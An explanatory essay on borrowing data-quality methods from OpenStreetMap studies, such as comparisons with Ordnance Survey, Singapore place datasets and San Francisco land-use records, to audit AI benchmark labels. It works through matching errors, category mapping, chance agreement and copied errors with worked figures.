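# Validating benchmark labels against authoritative references with methods from OpenStreetMap quality studies

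## Crowdsourced maps, benchmark labels and the case for borrowing a method

A benchmark, or test set, is a fixed collection of items with stored answers, called labels, that researchers use to score and compare AI models. A label might be "tiger" for a photograph, the letter of the right option for an exam question, or a record of which of two chatbot replies is better. A program compares the model's outputs with the labels and reports the share that match. This procedure does not check the labels themselves, many of which come from web pages or from crowd workers paid a small sum per answer.

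Geographers faced a similar problem when volunteers began to map the world. OpenStreetMap (OSM) is a free map that anyone can edit, and a planner who wants to use it has no obvious way to tell whether it is right. Researchers compared OSM with official maps and land-use records, and over the years they developed a set of measures for doing so. Those measures might also work for benchmark labels. The labels would be compared with a more trustworthy source, as OSM was with official maps, and the differences would show how far to trust the benchmark.

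### How labels go wrong

Large test sets need thousands of labels, so their builders use cheap sources. For ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted by what they show, the builders searched the web for each category's name and paid crowd workers to confirm that the pictures matched. In QuickDraw, a set of some 50 million doodles from an online game, the label is the word the player was asked to draw, whatever the drawing looks like. In sets of film reviews, the label "positive" or "negative" often comes from the reviewer's star rating.

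Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, estimated how many errors such shortcuts leave in ten widely used image, text and audio datasets. An algorithm flagged labels that looked doubtful given a trained model's predictions. Five crowd workers then reviewed each flagged item (or, in the two largest datasets, each item in a random sample of those flagged), and the researchers counted an error when fewer than three workers agreed with the given label. On average, the workers confirmed about half of the flags. The estimated error rates average at least 3.3% and range from 0.15% for the handwritten digits of MNIST to about 10% for QuickDraw. These are lower bounds because nobody checked the items the algorithm did not flag.

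Benchmarks also inherit errors from older datasets. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) examined seven benchmarks for language models and found mistakes that had been copied unchanged, sometimes into many variants of the same question. Other wrong labels came from the builders' rule for constructing the set, for instance an automatic judge that favoured the longer reply. Translation can also introduce errors, since a translated question may have a different right answer from the original. *Jais 3* (2026), a technical report on an Arabic-centred model, describes this problem in its audit of 15 benchmark sets.

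In one of Land and Bikel's items, a question about business etiquette in Japan, a model loses the point if it picks the sensible reply. The reply labeled better includes the claim that Japanese custom expects women to lead business meetings, while the one labeled worse covers hierarchy, formal titles and punctuality.

Suppose 5 labels in a test of 100 items are wrong. A model that answers every item correctly scores 95, while a model that matches all 100 labels, including the wrong ones, scores 100. Northcutt and colleagues therefore distinguish original accuracy, measured against the labels as published, from corrected accuracy, measured after people have repaired or removed the labels known to be wrong.

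Recent audits have found label errors that count against real models. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) examines the test portion of HH-RLHF, a set of paired chatbot replies in which people marked the one they preferred. An algorithm flagged 450 of the 8,552 pairs, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro confirmed that 191 were mislabeled. On those 191 pairs, three other language models contradicted the stored label 73% to 83% of the time. Because Gemini is also a language model, some of that agreement may come from shared taste. Taste matters less in tests that ask a model to extract facts from a text into fixed fields, but *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (2026) reports that many apparent model errors on such tests were mistakes in the benchmark's own answers, and that every public benchmark reviewed had a substantial number of these mistakes.

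### Volunteers' maps and official records

OpenStreetMap began in 2004. Its data consist of points, lines and areas, each with tags such as "building=residential" (Fonte, Patriarca, Minghini and colleagues, 2017, *Using OpenStreetMap to Create Land Use and Land Cover Maps*). A community wiki lists recommended tags, but contributors can invent their own. Contributors record positions with GPS devices or trace outlines from aerial photographs. Geographers call map data from members of the public volunteered geographic information (VGI), a term Michael Goodchild introduced in 2007.

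Commercial listings raise the same doubts for a different reason, which is that companies seldom document how they check their data, some of which comes from users. Companies such as Google and HERE supply points of interest (POIs), which record the position, name and type of places such as shops and schools. *Point-of-Interest (POI) Data Validation Methods* (2021) compared four POI datasets, including OSM and Google's, with Singapore Land Authority records for one densely built town. Positions were reasonably good, within 60 metres, but all four datasets had missing places and surplus ones.

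These studies compare OSM with an authoritative reference, meaning data from a body with recognised responsibility for it. For roads, that body is usually a national mapping agency. For land use in Europe, the reference is often the Urban Atlas or CORINE Land Cover, both products of the Copernicus programme. Specialists derive both largely from satellite images. The Urban Atlas covers cities and divides built-up land into 12 classes, while CORINE covers the whole continent in 44 classes and leaves out any area smaller than 25 hectares. New editions come out every few years, whereas OSM changes all the time. Official data also contain errors, and the stated accuracy of CORINE's classes is "greater than 85%".

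### Haklay's comparison of 2010

Muki Haklay, a geographer at University College London, set the pattern for later studies with *How Good is Volunteered Geographical Information?* (2010). He compared OSM in London and the rest of England with data from Ordnance Survey, Britain's national mapping agency, to find out whether volunteers had drawn roads in the right place and how much of the country they had mapped.

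He checked the position of motorways with a method that Goodchild and Hunter had published in 1997. Heidelberg University's *Exercise 03*, a course page, sets out the steps. The analyst draws a band of 20 metres around each motorway in the Ordnance Survey data, and a band of 1 metre around each OSM motorway to turn the line into an area. The score is the percentage of the OSM band that falls inside the Ordnance Survey band.

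Haklay compared OpenStreetMap with Ordnance Survey data and found an overlap of about 80% for motorways. OpenStreetMap positions were on average within about 6 metres of Ordnance Survey's, which is close enough for most uses of a street map.

Haklay also measured coverage, by comparing OpenStreetMap's total length of road in each square kilometre with the length in Meridian 2, an Ordnance Survey dataset. Four years into the project, volunteers had captured about 29% of the area of England, and about 24% of that consisted of lines without a full set of attributes, such as a street that was drawn but not named. The 6 metre figure for position has to be read together with the 29%, because it describes only the roads that volunteers had already mapped and would have been just as good if they had never mapped the rest of England.

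OpenStreetMap's coverage grew quickly. *Towards Quality Metrics for OpenStreetMap* (Mooney, Corcoran and Winstanley, 2010) cites later figures from Haklay that put coverage at 51.2% in early 2009 and 69.8% in March 2010. *A Historical Comparison of OpenStreetMap's Completeness in Britain* (2011) reports that by March 2011 OSM often contained more road than Meridian 2, because volunteers had added service roads, private roads and alleys that the official dataset leaves out. Large gaps remained in Wales, the North East and East Anglia. The gaps were not random. Richer areas seemed to have better maps, and the earliest coverage map shows a clear square around London, which matches the area where Yahoo had let volunteers trace its aerial photographs.

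Haklay's comparison is an extrinsic check, which compares the data with an outside reference. An intrinsic check uses only the data and their history. Mooney and colleagues did both. They measured the distance between neighbouring points on the outlines of lakes and other water features in OSM, which averaged 37 metres in Brittany and 101 metres in Latvia. Wide spacing suggests a crude outline. Measuring it requires no official map, but it doesn't show whether the lake is in the right place. For Ireland, they had official outlines and compared 900 pairs of lakes directly. Just over 30% of the pairs had very similar shapes, and more than half had clearly different ones.

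### Counting agreement on categories

Error in a road's mapped position is measured in metres. Most benchmark labels are categories, which are usually compared using a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often each label in one source coincides with each label in the other. For example, an official register and a volunteers' map of an invented town might both list the same 100 places, each either a restaurant or a shop.

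| | Register: restaurant | Register: shop | Total on the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Map: restaurant** | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| **Map: shop** | 14 | 46 | 60 |
| **Total in the register** | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The two sources agree on 36 + 46 = 82 places, so overall agreement is 82%. That figure combines two kinds of failure, which we can distinguish by looking at restaurants alone.

Completeness is the share of the reference's entries that the checked source also has. The register has 50 restaurants and the map shows 36 of them as restaurants, so completeness is 36/50, or 72%. Correctness is the share of the checked source's entries that match the reference. The map shows 40 restaurants and 36 of them match the register, so correctness is 36/40, or 90%. Most of the restaurants on the map are real, but more than a quarter of the town's restaurants are not shown as restaurants. For shops the pattern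 reverses, with completeness at 46/50, or 92%, and correctness at 46/60, or about 77%.

If the volunteers had left some restaurants off the map, the table would need another row for absent places. Those restaurants would still count among the register's 50 and would lower completeness in the same way. Machine-learning researchers call completeness "recall" and correctness "precision", while satellite-mapping specialists call them "producer's accuracy" and "user's accuracy". Kappa, which adjusts agreement for chance, is calculated from the same table.

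For a benchmark, the table's rows hold the stored labels and the columns hold the reference's labels. The map's 14 mislabelled restaurants then correspond to test items whose stored label is "shop", and a model that correctly answers "restaurant" loses a point on each.

### Six elements of data quality

A map can be wrong in more than position, coverage and category. The 2013 edition of the international standard ISO 19157 divides the quality of geographic data into six elements, and the Singapore study sorts its 23 validation methods under them. The table pairs each element with a proposed counterpart in a test set.

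| Element | On a map | Proposed counterpart in a test set |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Places missing from the data, or surplus places in it | Objects in a picture that nobody labelled, or labels for objects that are not there |
| Logical consistency | Breaches of the data's own rules, such as a bus stop inside a building | An answer key that points to an option that does not exist, or two identical options of which only one counts as right |
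| Positional accuracy | Distance between the recorded and the true position | Bounding boxes (the rectangles that mark objects in a picture) that sit in the wrong place |
| Temporal quality | Wrong dates or opening hours, or records that are out of date | Answers that were right when someone wrote them and have since become outdated |
| Thematic accuracy | Wrong names or types of place | Wrong classes, wrong answer letters, or the wrong reply marked as better |
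| Usability | Fit between the data and what a user needs | Whether the labels are good enough to score or rank the models in question |

The Open Geospatial Consortium (OGC), which sets standards for map data, already applies the ISO elements to labelled data for AI systems that interpret satellite images. In OGC's *Training Data Markup Language for Artificial Intelligence (TrainingDML-AI) Part 1* (2026), completeness covers missing and surplus labels, and thematic accuracy covers whether labels have the right class. The standard also suggests the balance between classes as a quality element, though maps do not need it. The counterparts for the other elements in the table extend the same idea to test sets in general.

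ISO's *Geographic information — Data quality* (2022), the final draft of the revised standard, removes usability from the list and replaces the term "thematic accuracy" with "thematic quality". It defines accuracy as closeness to the true value, but a note allows a reference value "that is accepted as true" to be used instead. Every extrinsic check makes that substitution. Haklay, for example, measured how far OSM roads lay from their positions in Ordnance Survey data, not from the actual roads.

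### The case in six premises

The argument for borrowing the method is that comparing a benchmark's labels with an authoritative reference can show whether they are fit for scoring AI models. This conclusion depends on six premises.

1. **Analysts can pair the items with reference entries under shared categories.** Haklay could set a motorway in one dataset beside the same motorway in the other. A test item likewise has an identifiable counterpart in the reference, and the two sources use categories that mean the same thing.

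2. **The measure reflects correctness, not chance or coverage.** A high figure means that the labels are right. It does not come from one very common category on which almost any two sources would agree, or from leaving out the items for which the reference has no entry.

3. **The reference is better than the labels and errs independently of them.** Where the two differ, the label is usually at fault. Where they match, the reason is that both are right, and not that both contain the same mistake.

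4. **Someone can obtain a reference.** For the roads of England one already existed. For a benchmark, a body with recognised responsibility has published the answers, or experts can produce them at a bearable cost.

5. **Each item has one right label.** A stretch of road has one true position, and a test item has one true answer, so any departure from it is an error.

6. **The resulting figure shows whether the labels are good enough for their use.** ISO's *Geographic information — Data quality* (2023), the revised standard as published, sets no minimum level of quality and leaves that to the specification of each product. The main use of a benchmark is to compare models, so a figure such as 95% agreement has to tell its reader whether the comparison holds.

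## Matching entries and aligning category schemes

The first premise is that analysts can pair items with reference entries under shared categories. This was easy for Haklay's motorways, which are few and numbered, but it is harder for a town full of shops. *Point-of-Interest (POI) Data Validation Methods*, the Singapore study of four place datasets, gives enough detail to work out how much the pairing itself affected the results.

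### Pairing places in Tampines

The town was Tampines, where about 260,000 people live on 21 square kilometres among malls, schools and business parks. The four datasets came from OSM, Google, HERE and OneMap, the Singapore government's public map. The reference was a licensed dataset from the Singapore Land Authority, the national mapping agency, and contained 557 places in the town. In the results, the researchers call the four sources A to D to keep readers from ranking the providers.

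The datasets have no common identifiers, so a program matched their entries using the method from *An End-to-end Point of Interest (POI) Conflation Framework* (Low, Tekler and Cheah, 2021). For each place, the program keeps only the reference entries within 100 metres, because earlier studies had found records of the same place that far apart. It then sorts the words in each name alphabetically, so that "Chicken Noodle Restaurant" and "Restaurant Chicken Noodle" become identical, and counts the single-character edits needed to turn one name into the other.

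Addresses require a different comparison, since neighbours often share everything except a block number. The program gives each word in an address this weight:

frequency of the word in the address × log(N / n)

Here N is the number of nearby addresses and n is the number of them that contain the word. A street name that appears in all N addresses gets a weight of log(1) = 0, while a block number that appears in only one gets a large weight. A trained classifier then uses the name and address scores to predict whether the two records match.

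Low and colleagues labelled 200 matching pairs and 8,498 non-matching pairs by hand, in an area around a business park. They trained the classifier on three quarters of the pairs and tested it on the rest. Its overall accuracy was 97.2%, and its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on matches and non-matches, was 97.6%.

Those figures make the classifier look more reliable than it is, because only 2.3% of the pairs are true matches. A program that answered "no match" every time would reach an overall accuracy of 97.7%. Let s be the share of true matches that the classifier finds, and t the share of non-matches that it rejects. Then (s + t)/2 = 0.976 and 0.023s + 0.977t = 0.972, which gives s ≈ 0.98 and t ≈ 0.972. At these rates, the classifier would accept 196 true matches and about 240 false ones across all the labelled pairs, so more than half of the accepted pairs would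 be wrong. By the same arithmetic, a simpler string comparison that Low and colleagues also tried would accept only about 100 false pairs, but it would miss about 35 of the 200 true ones. The rates in Tampines as a whole may differ, because a business park has a different mix of places.

The table gives the results for the four sources. The third column shows correctness and the fourth shows completeness, in the sense used in the previous section.

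| Source | Places listed | Share of them found in the reference | Share of the reference found in the source | Matches that were many-to-one | Same place type, exact wording | Same place type, mapped by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,206 | 2.8% | 5.4% | 27.5% | 0% | 4.3% |
| B | 1,210 | 40.7% | 44.0% | 71.2% | 21.7% | 23.5% |
| C | 9,618 | 7.3% | 56.6% | 40.6% | 12.6% | 13.8% |
| D | 631 | 26.5% | 34.6% | 13.3% | 29.3% | 32.9% |

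### Why the figures are so low

More than nine in ten of the places in source C have no match in the Land Authority's dataset, but this doesn't show that they don't exist. The dataset covers only 27 types of place, and most of its entries are cash machines, schools, political venues and doctors, so a noodle shop could be missing from it and still exist.

To see how much this matters, the researchers repeated the comparison for schools alone, which the reference does cover. For source B, correctness (the share of its places found in the reference) rose from 40.7% to 82.5%, and completeness (the share of the reference found in the source) rose from 44% to 99%. Most of B's apparent errors had come from the difference in coverage. For source D, correctness rose from 26.5% to 57.9%, while completeness fell slightly. For source C, correctness reached only 22.2%, so the difference in coverage does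 not fully explain C's surplus.

The last two columns cover only places the program had matched. Even among these, the two sources gave the same place type in 29.3% of cases at best. This is partly due to wording, since an exact comparison treats "school" and "primary school" as different types. The researchers therefore mapped the types by hand, but this raised agreement by only one to four percentage points. They mapped cautiously and left vague types without a counterpart, including "establishment", one of the most common types in source C.

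Many-to-one matches are a bigger problem. In one case the program matched 68 records from source C, most of them shops and restaurants in and around a mall, to the reference's single entry for the mall. Each restaurant then counts as a type disagreement, although both records are right. We can get a rough upper limit on this effect from the published figures if we assume that no many-to-one match agreed on type, so that all the agreement came from one-to-one matches. With the hand mapping, the one-to-one matches would then agree in about 82% of cases for source B (0.235 divided by 0.288), but in only 38% for D, 23% for C and 6% for A. Many-to-one matching could therefore explain nearly all of B's disagreement, but it can't explain most of the disagreement in the other three sources.

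False matches probably account for some of the remainder. If a share p of the accepted pairs is correct, the measured agreement is

p × a + (1 − p) × c

where a is the agreement among correct pairs and c is the agreement among false ones, which is mostly luck. With p at 0.45, as in the calculation above, two flawless datasets would agree on type in 45% of cases plus whatever luck added. Nobody can tell from the published numbers how many of the disagreements are wrong place types and how many are wrong pairs.

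The pairing also affects the finding that positions were accurate to within 60 metres. The program only considers reference entries within 100 metres, so larger errors cannot appear in the results. If places were spread evenly, a random neighbour within that radius would be 67 metres away on average, which is not much worse than the reported figure. The name comparison has a similar problem, because the program selects pairs with similar names before the study measures that similarity. *Point-of-Interest (POI) Data Validation Methods* itself warns that such results may be artefacts of the matching.

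### Pairing a question with its source

Some benchmark audits do not need to match entries, because experts relabel the same photographs or questions and each new label is already linked to its item. Matching is necessary when the items were scraped from elsewhere and an auditor wants to check the stored answers against the original source, such as an exam board's official key.

The Tampines steps have close equivalents in a benchmark audit. Instead of applying the 100-metre filter, the auditor might compare each question only with questions from the same subject and year. The program would then score how similar the texts are, and a person would label a sample of pairs to estimate the program's error rate.

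Weighting words by rarity carries over less well from addresses to exam questions. Rare words help tell two addresses apart, but the most important word in an exam question may be a common one. "Which of these is not a mammal?" has a different answer without "not", yet a program that discounted common words would treat the two versions as nearly identical. The auditor also has to compare the text of the options rather than their letters, because the correct letter can change if the scraped copy lists the same four options in a different order.

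Matches can also be many-to-one. Land and Bikel found variants of a question that all carried the same copied mistake. These variants would all match a single entry in the official key, so one mistake would count many times. An auditor can count both the variants and the distinct questions.

Label errors are rarer than the disagreements in Tampines, so benchmark audits are more sensitive to false pairs. Suppose a four-option test has an error rate of 3.3%, Northcutt and colleagues' average, and 2% of the pairs are false. If false pairs agree by chance a quarter of the time, the formula above gives a measured error rate of about 4.7%.

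### Deciding whether two answers are the same

Once the auditor has paired two multiple-choice questions, comparing the answers is simple. Free-text answers are harder to compare because different strings can mean the same thing. *TinyV* (2025) gives examples in which a program marked a correct answer wrong because the answer lacked a space or had "∞" where the stored answer had "+∞". Other cases require some knowledge, such as recognising that "3 hours" and "180 minutes" are equal.

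Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, measured how often rule-based checkers make such mistakes in mathematics. The study rewrote 4,990 stored answers, 2,000 of them synthetic, in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a full stop. Any checker that rejects a rewrite has therefore made an error, so no human grader has to confirm it. Four widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites in formats they claim to handle. Without the synthetic answers, the range was 57.5% to 88.3%. Two of the four were different settings of one software library, yet they gave different verdicts on 49.9% of the pairs of original and rewritten answers. In the library's default setting, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures.

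One of the checkers also accepted wrong answers because it allowed a relative error of one part in ten thousand. For example, it passed 10,001 when the right answer was 10,000. The same checker crashed on 12.7% of the rewrites and returned no verdict. An auditor who counted these crashes as disagreements would wrongly report them as label errors.

These percentages are not error rates for any particular benchmark, because real answers do not contain full stops and stray spaces in the proportions that Xin used. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three rule-based checkers on real model responses. When a checker accepted an answer, it was right more than 99% of the time. But the checkers recognised only 86% of the correct answers on average, and 78% on the hardest of four problem sets. They also missed more correct answers from stronger models. Outside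 mathematics, rule-based checkers can miss a far larger share of correct answers. *General-Reasoner* (2025) reports that one accepted only 22.2% of 50,000 answers, from a range of subjects, that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had judged correct. It had the most trouble with lists and free text.

The alternative is to give a language model both answers and ask whether they match. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) tested this on two multiple-choice benchmarks with the options removed. Recent models agreed with human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other. However, the test included only questions that had a single right answer and made sense without their options. This condition removed more than half of the questions and shifted the remainder towards science and mathematics, so the agreement result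 applies only to the questions that remained.

When language models misjudge answers, they tend to accept wrong ones rather than reject right ones. In *VisualNeedle* (2026), a test of visual search, a program first looked for exact matches, and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the remaining answers. People then checked 1,800 of the verdicts and disagreed with 64. The automatic procedure had accepted a wrong answer in 61 of these cases and rejected a right one in 3. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) found the same tendency in most model-based checkers. One model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers on a set of mathematics problems, while another accepted 2% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

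Most of these studies compare a model's response with a stored answer. In a label audit, the same software would compare the stored answer with the reference's answer. Both are usually short and tidy, so the checkers may fail less often, although Xin did start from stored answers. The direction of the errors matters in an audit because a checker that is too strict reports label errors that don't exist, while one that is too lenient misses real ones. Even the good result in *VisualNeedle*, 64 mistakes in 1,800, is an error rate of 3.6%, about as high as the average label error rate an audit would try to measure.

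### Mapping one set of labels onto another

Even when entries are matched correctly, the two sources may categorise places differently. Low and colleagues give the example of a place that Google calls a restaurant, while the Land Authority may list it as an eating establishment, OneMap as a hawker centre and OSM as a food court. The number of categories also varies, which rules out a one-to-one mapping between schemes. Sun, Hu and colleagues reviewed 41 papers on matching place records in *Conflating point of interest (POI) data*, and cite a comparison in which Foursquare had 385 categories and Yelp had 668.

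The review describes three ways to align two schemes. Researchers can look up how closely two category names are related in WordNet, a database that links English words by meaning. They can also merge the schemes by hand, or use a neural network to turn each name into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and measure how close the lists are. Low and colleagues used embeddings, accepted only matches with a similarity of at least 0.95, and left the remaining types for a person to resolve. *An openly available OpenStreetMap-to-Foursquare category benchmark for points of interest* (2025) has since provided a test set for this task.

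In Tampines the researchers compared place types by exact wording, WordNet similarity and hand mapping. For source C, the average WordNet similarity was 0.529, although only 13.8% of the matched places had the same type under the hand mapping. The high score came largely from "establishment", which is close to almost every kind of place in WordNet. "Police" also scored as fairly close to "office" and "service". Exact wording had understated agreement and WordNet overstated it, much as rule-based checkers reject too many answers and language models accept too many.

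Hand mapping avoids the crudest of these mistakes, but it requires judgement, and a single decision can change the result. Suppose a test set labels each of 100 film reviews "positive" or "negative", and experts sort the same reviews into "positive", "mixed" and "negative". The experts call 80 reviews positive or negative, and disagree with the test set on 4 of them. They call the other 20 mixed, and the test set labels 14 of those positive and 6 negative.

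If the auditor counts "mixed" as negative, the 14 positive labels on mixed reviews become errors and the error rate is 18%. If "mixed" counts as positive, the rate is 10%. If the auditor leaves the mixed reviews out, the rate is 4 in 80, or 5%. The labels and the experts' opinions are the same in all three cases. None of the three choices is obviously wrong, and the best one depends on what the test is for. With finer categories, experts may also disagree about where an item belongs.

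### What to report with an agreement figure

The first premise holds most easily when someone labels the same items again under the same categories. Otherwise it depends on the matching and the mapping, and both can introduce errors as large as those the auditor hopes to find. Xin recommends that anyone who uses an automatic checker report its name, version, settings and software environment, along with the share of cases in which it returned a verdict. For a comparison of labels with a reference, the evidence from Tampines adds several more items:

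- How many items each source contains, and what share of each found a partner in the other. The auditor should also say which kinds of item the reference does not cover.
- The share of accepted pairs that are correct, and the share of true pairs that the program found, measured on a hand-checked sample with a realistic number of non-matches. Accuracy is not enough, since the Tampines classifier scored above 97% and may still have accepted more false pairs than true ones.
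- How many matches were many-to-one, and the agreement figure with and without them.
- The full mapping between the two sets of labels, including the labels that have no counterpart, and the result under at least one other defensible mapping.
- For free-text answers, how often the checker wrongly rejects and how often it wrongly accepts, as two separate rates.

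## Agreement between sources and accuracy against an official record

High agreement between two sources doesn't guarantee that their labels are right, even when every pair is matched correctly. Sources often agree by chance when one category is very common, and they can also agree because they share a mistake. *Quantitative Comparison of Open-Source Data for Fine-Grain Mapping of Land Use* (Deng and Newsam, 2017) shows how well agreement indicates accuracy by comparing four sources of map data for San Francisco with each other and then with the city's own land-use record.

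### Labelling the parcels of San Francisco

The comparison covered 245,003 parcels, the plots of land in the city's records. Google Places supplied 55,126 place records, the Yellow Pages 42,183 and Bing Maps 7,601. The OSM download contained 193,069 records, but only 10,439 of them had a tag that described land use.

Deng and Newsam first translated each source's place types by hand into a classification from the American Planning Association, which sorts land by function at three levels of detail. For example, food services is a subclass of the top-level class "general sales or services". They then gave each parcel the class of every place on it, so a parcel could have several classes. If a place was not on a parcel, they assigned it to the nearest parcel within 10 metres, or dropped it if there was none.

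OSM also contains outlines of buildings and districts, and every parcel an outline touched was assigned the class of that outline. This is how about 10,000 records labeled 34,818 parcels as private housing. Even so, no source had more than 50,000 usable records, and each source left most of the city's parcels unlabeled.

### Agreement between pairs of sources

Deng and Newsam compared pairs of sources using intersection over union, the number of parcels that both sources put in a class divided by the number that at least one of them did. Google put 10,481 parcels under sales and services, the Yellow Pages put 8,661 there, and 6,323 parcels were on both lists. Together the lists contain 10,481 + 8,661 − 6,323 = 12,819 parcels, so the agreement is 6,323/12,819, or 49.33%. This was the best result for any pair at the top level. One subclass, food services, reached 52.11%, but most classes were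 far lower.

Intersection over union depends heavily on the size of the sources. Bing classified only 1,617 parcels as sales and services, against Google's 10,481, so their agreement could not have exceeded 15.4%. The score was 12.82%, which was low because Bing listed so few parcels. The two sources seldom conflicted, and 85% of Bing's parcels were also on Google's list. A benchmark auditor would have the same problem with a reference that covered a tenth of the test items, because intersection over union could not exceed 10% even if every answer matched.

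### Accuracy against the city's record

For the second comparison, Deng and Newsam treated the city's record as the truth. The record has broader classes than the planners' scheme, and six of them could be matched to the sources. Each cell gives correctness (precision), then completeness (recall).

| Class in the city's record | Parcels in the class | Bing | Google | Yellow Pages | OSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
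| Culture, institutions, education | 3,701 | 0.56 / 0.01 | 0.43 / 0.16 | 0.44 / 0.12 | 0.41 / 0.22 |
| Retail and entertainment | 4,513 | 0.27 / 0.04 | 0.17 / 0.28 | 0.21 / 0.20 | 0.25 / 0.12 |
| Hotels and visitor services | 508 | 0.35 / 0.11 | 0.26 / 0.30 | 0.33 / 0.26 | 0.89 / 0.09 |
| Medical | 359 | 0.08 / 0.00 | 0.07 / 0.42 | 0.10 / 0.29 | 0.07 / 0.18 |
| Offices | 2,138 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.22 / 0.03 | 0.26 / 0.06 | 0.29 / 0.00 |
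| Housing | 179,028 | – | – | – | 0.81 / 0.16 |

Completeness never reaches 0.5, and correctness does so in only three cells, one of which is based on just 68 parcels. Google labeled 42% of the city's medical parcels as medical, but only 151 of its 2,055 medical labels match the record. Deng and Newsam concluded that these sources are not sufficient on their own for detailed land-use mapping.

### What random labels would score

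OSM's correctness of 0.81 for housing is one of the two best results in the table, but it is only eight percentage points above the base rate. Housing makes up 179,028 of the 245,003 parcels, so assigning the housing label to parcels at random would be correct 73% of the time.

OSM's correctness for hotels is similar, at 0.89, but much further above chance. Only 508 parcels (0.2%) are in the hotel class, so a random guess would be right about once in 480 attempts. The sample is small, however. OSM labelled 53 parcels as hotels, of which 47 match the official record, and it missed the other 461 hotel parcels.

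A source can do much better than chance and still be of little use. Google's correctness for medical parcels is about 50 times the base rate of 0.15%, yet more than nine in ten of its medical labels are wrong according to the record. Kappa combines the raw figure and the comparison with chance into one number, but a reader needs to see both.

Benchmarks in which one label is very common have the same problem as the housing parcels. If 95% of the comments in a moderation test are harmless, a file that marks every comment "harmless" agrees with a perfect reference on 95% of them, but its completeness for harmful comments is zero.

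### Shops below flats

Some of the apparent errors in San Francisco may be correct labels, because the city gives each parcel a single class even if it has several uses. According to DataSF, the city's open-data service, a parcel counts as mixed unless one non-residential use takes up at least 80% of the total. Deng and Newsam left out both mixed-use classes, one with housing and one without, because they found them too broad and ambiguous.

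Although the mixed-use class was dropped from the table, labels on its parcels seem to have stayed in the calculation. Deng and Newsam do not say so, but it can be inferred from their published tables. The denominator of Google's medical score is 2,055 parcels, which is every parcel that Google labelled as medical in the earlier comparison between sources. The denominators match in the same way for every class except retail. If this inference is right, a shop that Google correctly listed on the ground floor of a block of flats counted as an error, because the official class was "mixed use with housing" and none of Google's labels could match it.

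The six classes in the table contain 190,247 parcels. The other 54,756, or 22% of the city's parcels, are mixed, industrial, vacant or in some other class, and any label there would have lowered a source's correctness. Shops and doctors' offices are probably more common on mixed-use parcels than elsewhere, so the effect could be large, but the published figures don't show how many labels fell on such parcels, so nobody can calculate it from them. Completeness is unaffected because its denominators contain only parcels in the class being measured.

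The official record has a further weakness as a reference for shops and offices because it was partly a business listing, much like the sources under test. According to DataSF, the city took its business data from Dun & Bradstreet, a commercial supplier, and assigned each business to the closest parcel. The city still used Dun & Bradstreet for *San Francisco Land Use 2023* (2023), and it warns in the notes to that edition that it cannot guarantee accuracy.

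### When agreement is a sign of accuracy

The city's record contains only broad classes, so Deng and Newsam had no official data for the finer ones. They suggested that high agreement between several sources can indicate that each is accurate, especially when no better reference is available. We can test this on the broad classes, for which they published both the agreement between sources and the accuracy against the city's record.

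Google and the Yellow Pages both labelled 631 parcels as medical. Only 104 of all the Yellow Pages' medical labels match the city's record, so at least 527 of the 631 (84%) are wrong by that record, though some may be mixed-use parcels with a real doctor's office. By contrast, OSM's hotel labels were the most accurate in the table, but OSM and Google agreed on only 6 hotel parcels, less than 1% of those that either source labelled as hotels.

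A short calculation shows when the suggestion would hold. Suppose two sources each give every item one of K labels, and the first is right with probability a and the second with probability b. Assume that, given the true label, their errors are independent, so a mistake by one source does not predict a mistake by the other. Assume also that each source's errors are spread evenly over the K − 1 wrong labels.

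The sources can agree in two ways. Both are right with probability ab. Both are wrong with probability (1 − a)(1 − b), and in that case the second source has the same wrong label as the first with probability 1/(K − 1). Therefore:

agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)/(K − 1)

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) averages this expression over questions with different numbers of options to calculate how often two language models would agree by chance.

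If two sources make independent errors and each is right on 90% of four-option questions, they agree on 81.3% of the questions (0.81 + 0.01/3), and 99.6% of their shared answers are right. If each is right only 70% of the time, 94% of their shared answers are still right. Deng and Newsam's suggestion is therefore sound when errors are independent, because an answer that two sources share is then much more reliable than an answer from one.

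The agreement figure still doesn't show which source is wrong. Two sources would also agree on 81.3% of the questions if one were perfect and the other were right 81.3% of the time, regardless of which one was perfect. Comparing three or more sources can give an estimate of each one's accuracy, provided that their errors are independent.

### Sources that copy one another

If the second source copies the first, they agree on every item, however bad the first one is. Partial copying is harder to notice. Suppose two sources are each right 70% of the time on four-option questions, and the second copies half of its answers from the first. Their agreement rises from 52% to 76%. An analyst who assumed the errors were independent would conclude from the 76% that both sources were about 87% accurate. Only 78% of the answers they agreed on would be right, compared with 94% without copying.

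Deng and Newsam did not check whether Google and the Yellow Pages had bought data from the same suppliers. Shared suppliers would have raised the agreement between the two sources.

Asking one language model the same question many times is close to copying a single source. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), 53 people ran models 50 times per question, including on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, gave the same answer in at least 80% of the runs on 77% of the cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases.

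### Labels confirmed by several people or several models

Benchmark builders often ask several crowd workers about each item and keep the majority answer. If five workers are each right 80% of the time and make independent errors, the majority is right 94% of the time. If the same blurred photograph or ambiguous instruction misleads all five, the majority is no better than one worker. Real groups of workers fall between these cases, since they see the same item and read the same instructions.

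Some builders now use language models instead. *CausalVerify* (2026), a benchmark on causal analysis in research papers, takes its reference labels from a vote among four models. A person who labelled 30 of the papers without seeing the votes chose the same type of method as the models for 18 of them (60%). This probably understates agreement across the whole benchmark, because the models had disagreed on 21 of the 30 papers, a larger share than in the full set.

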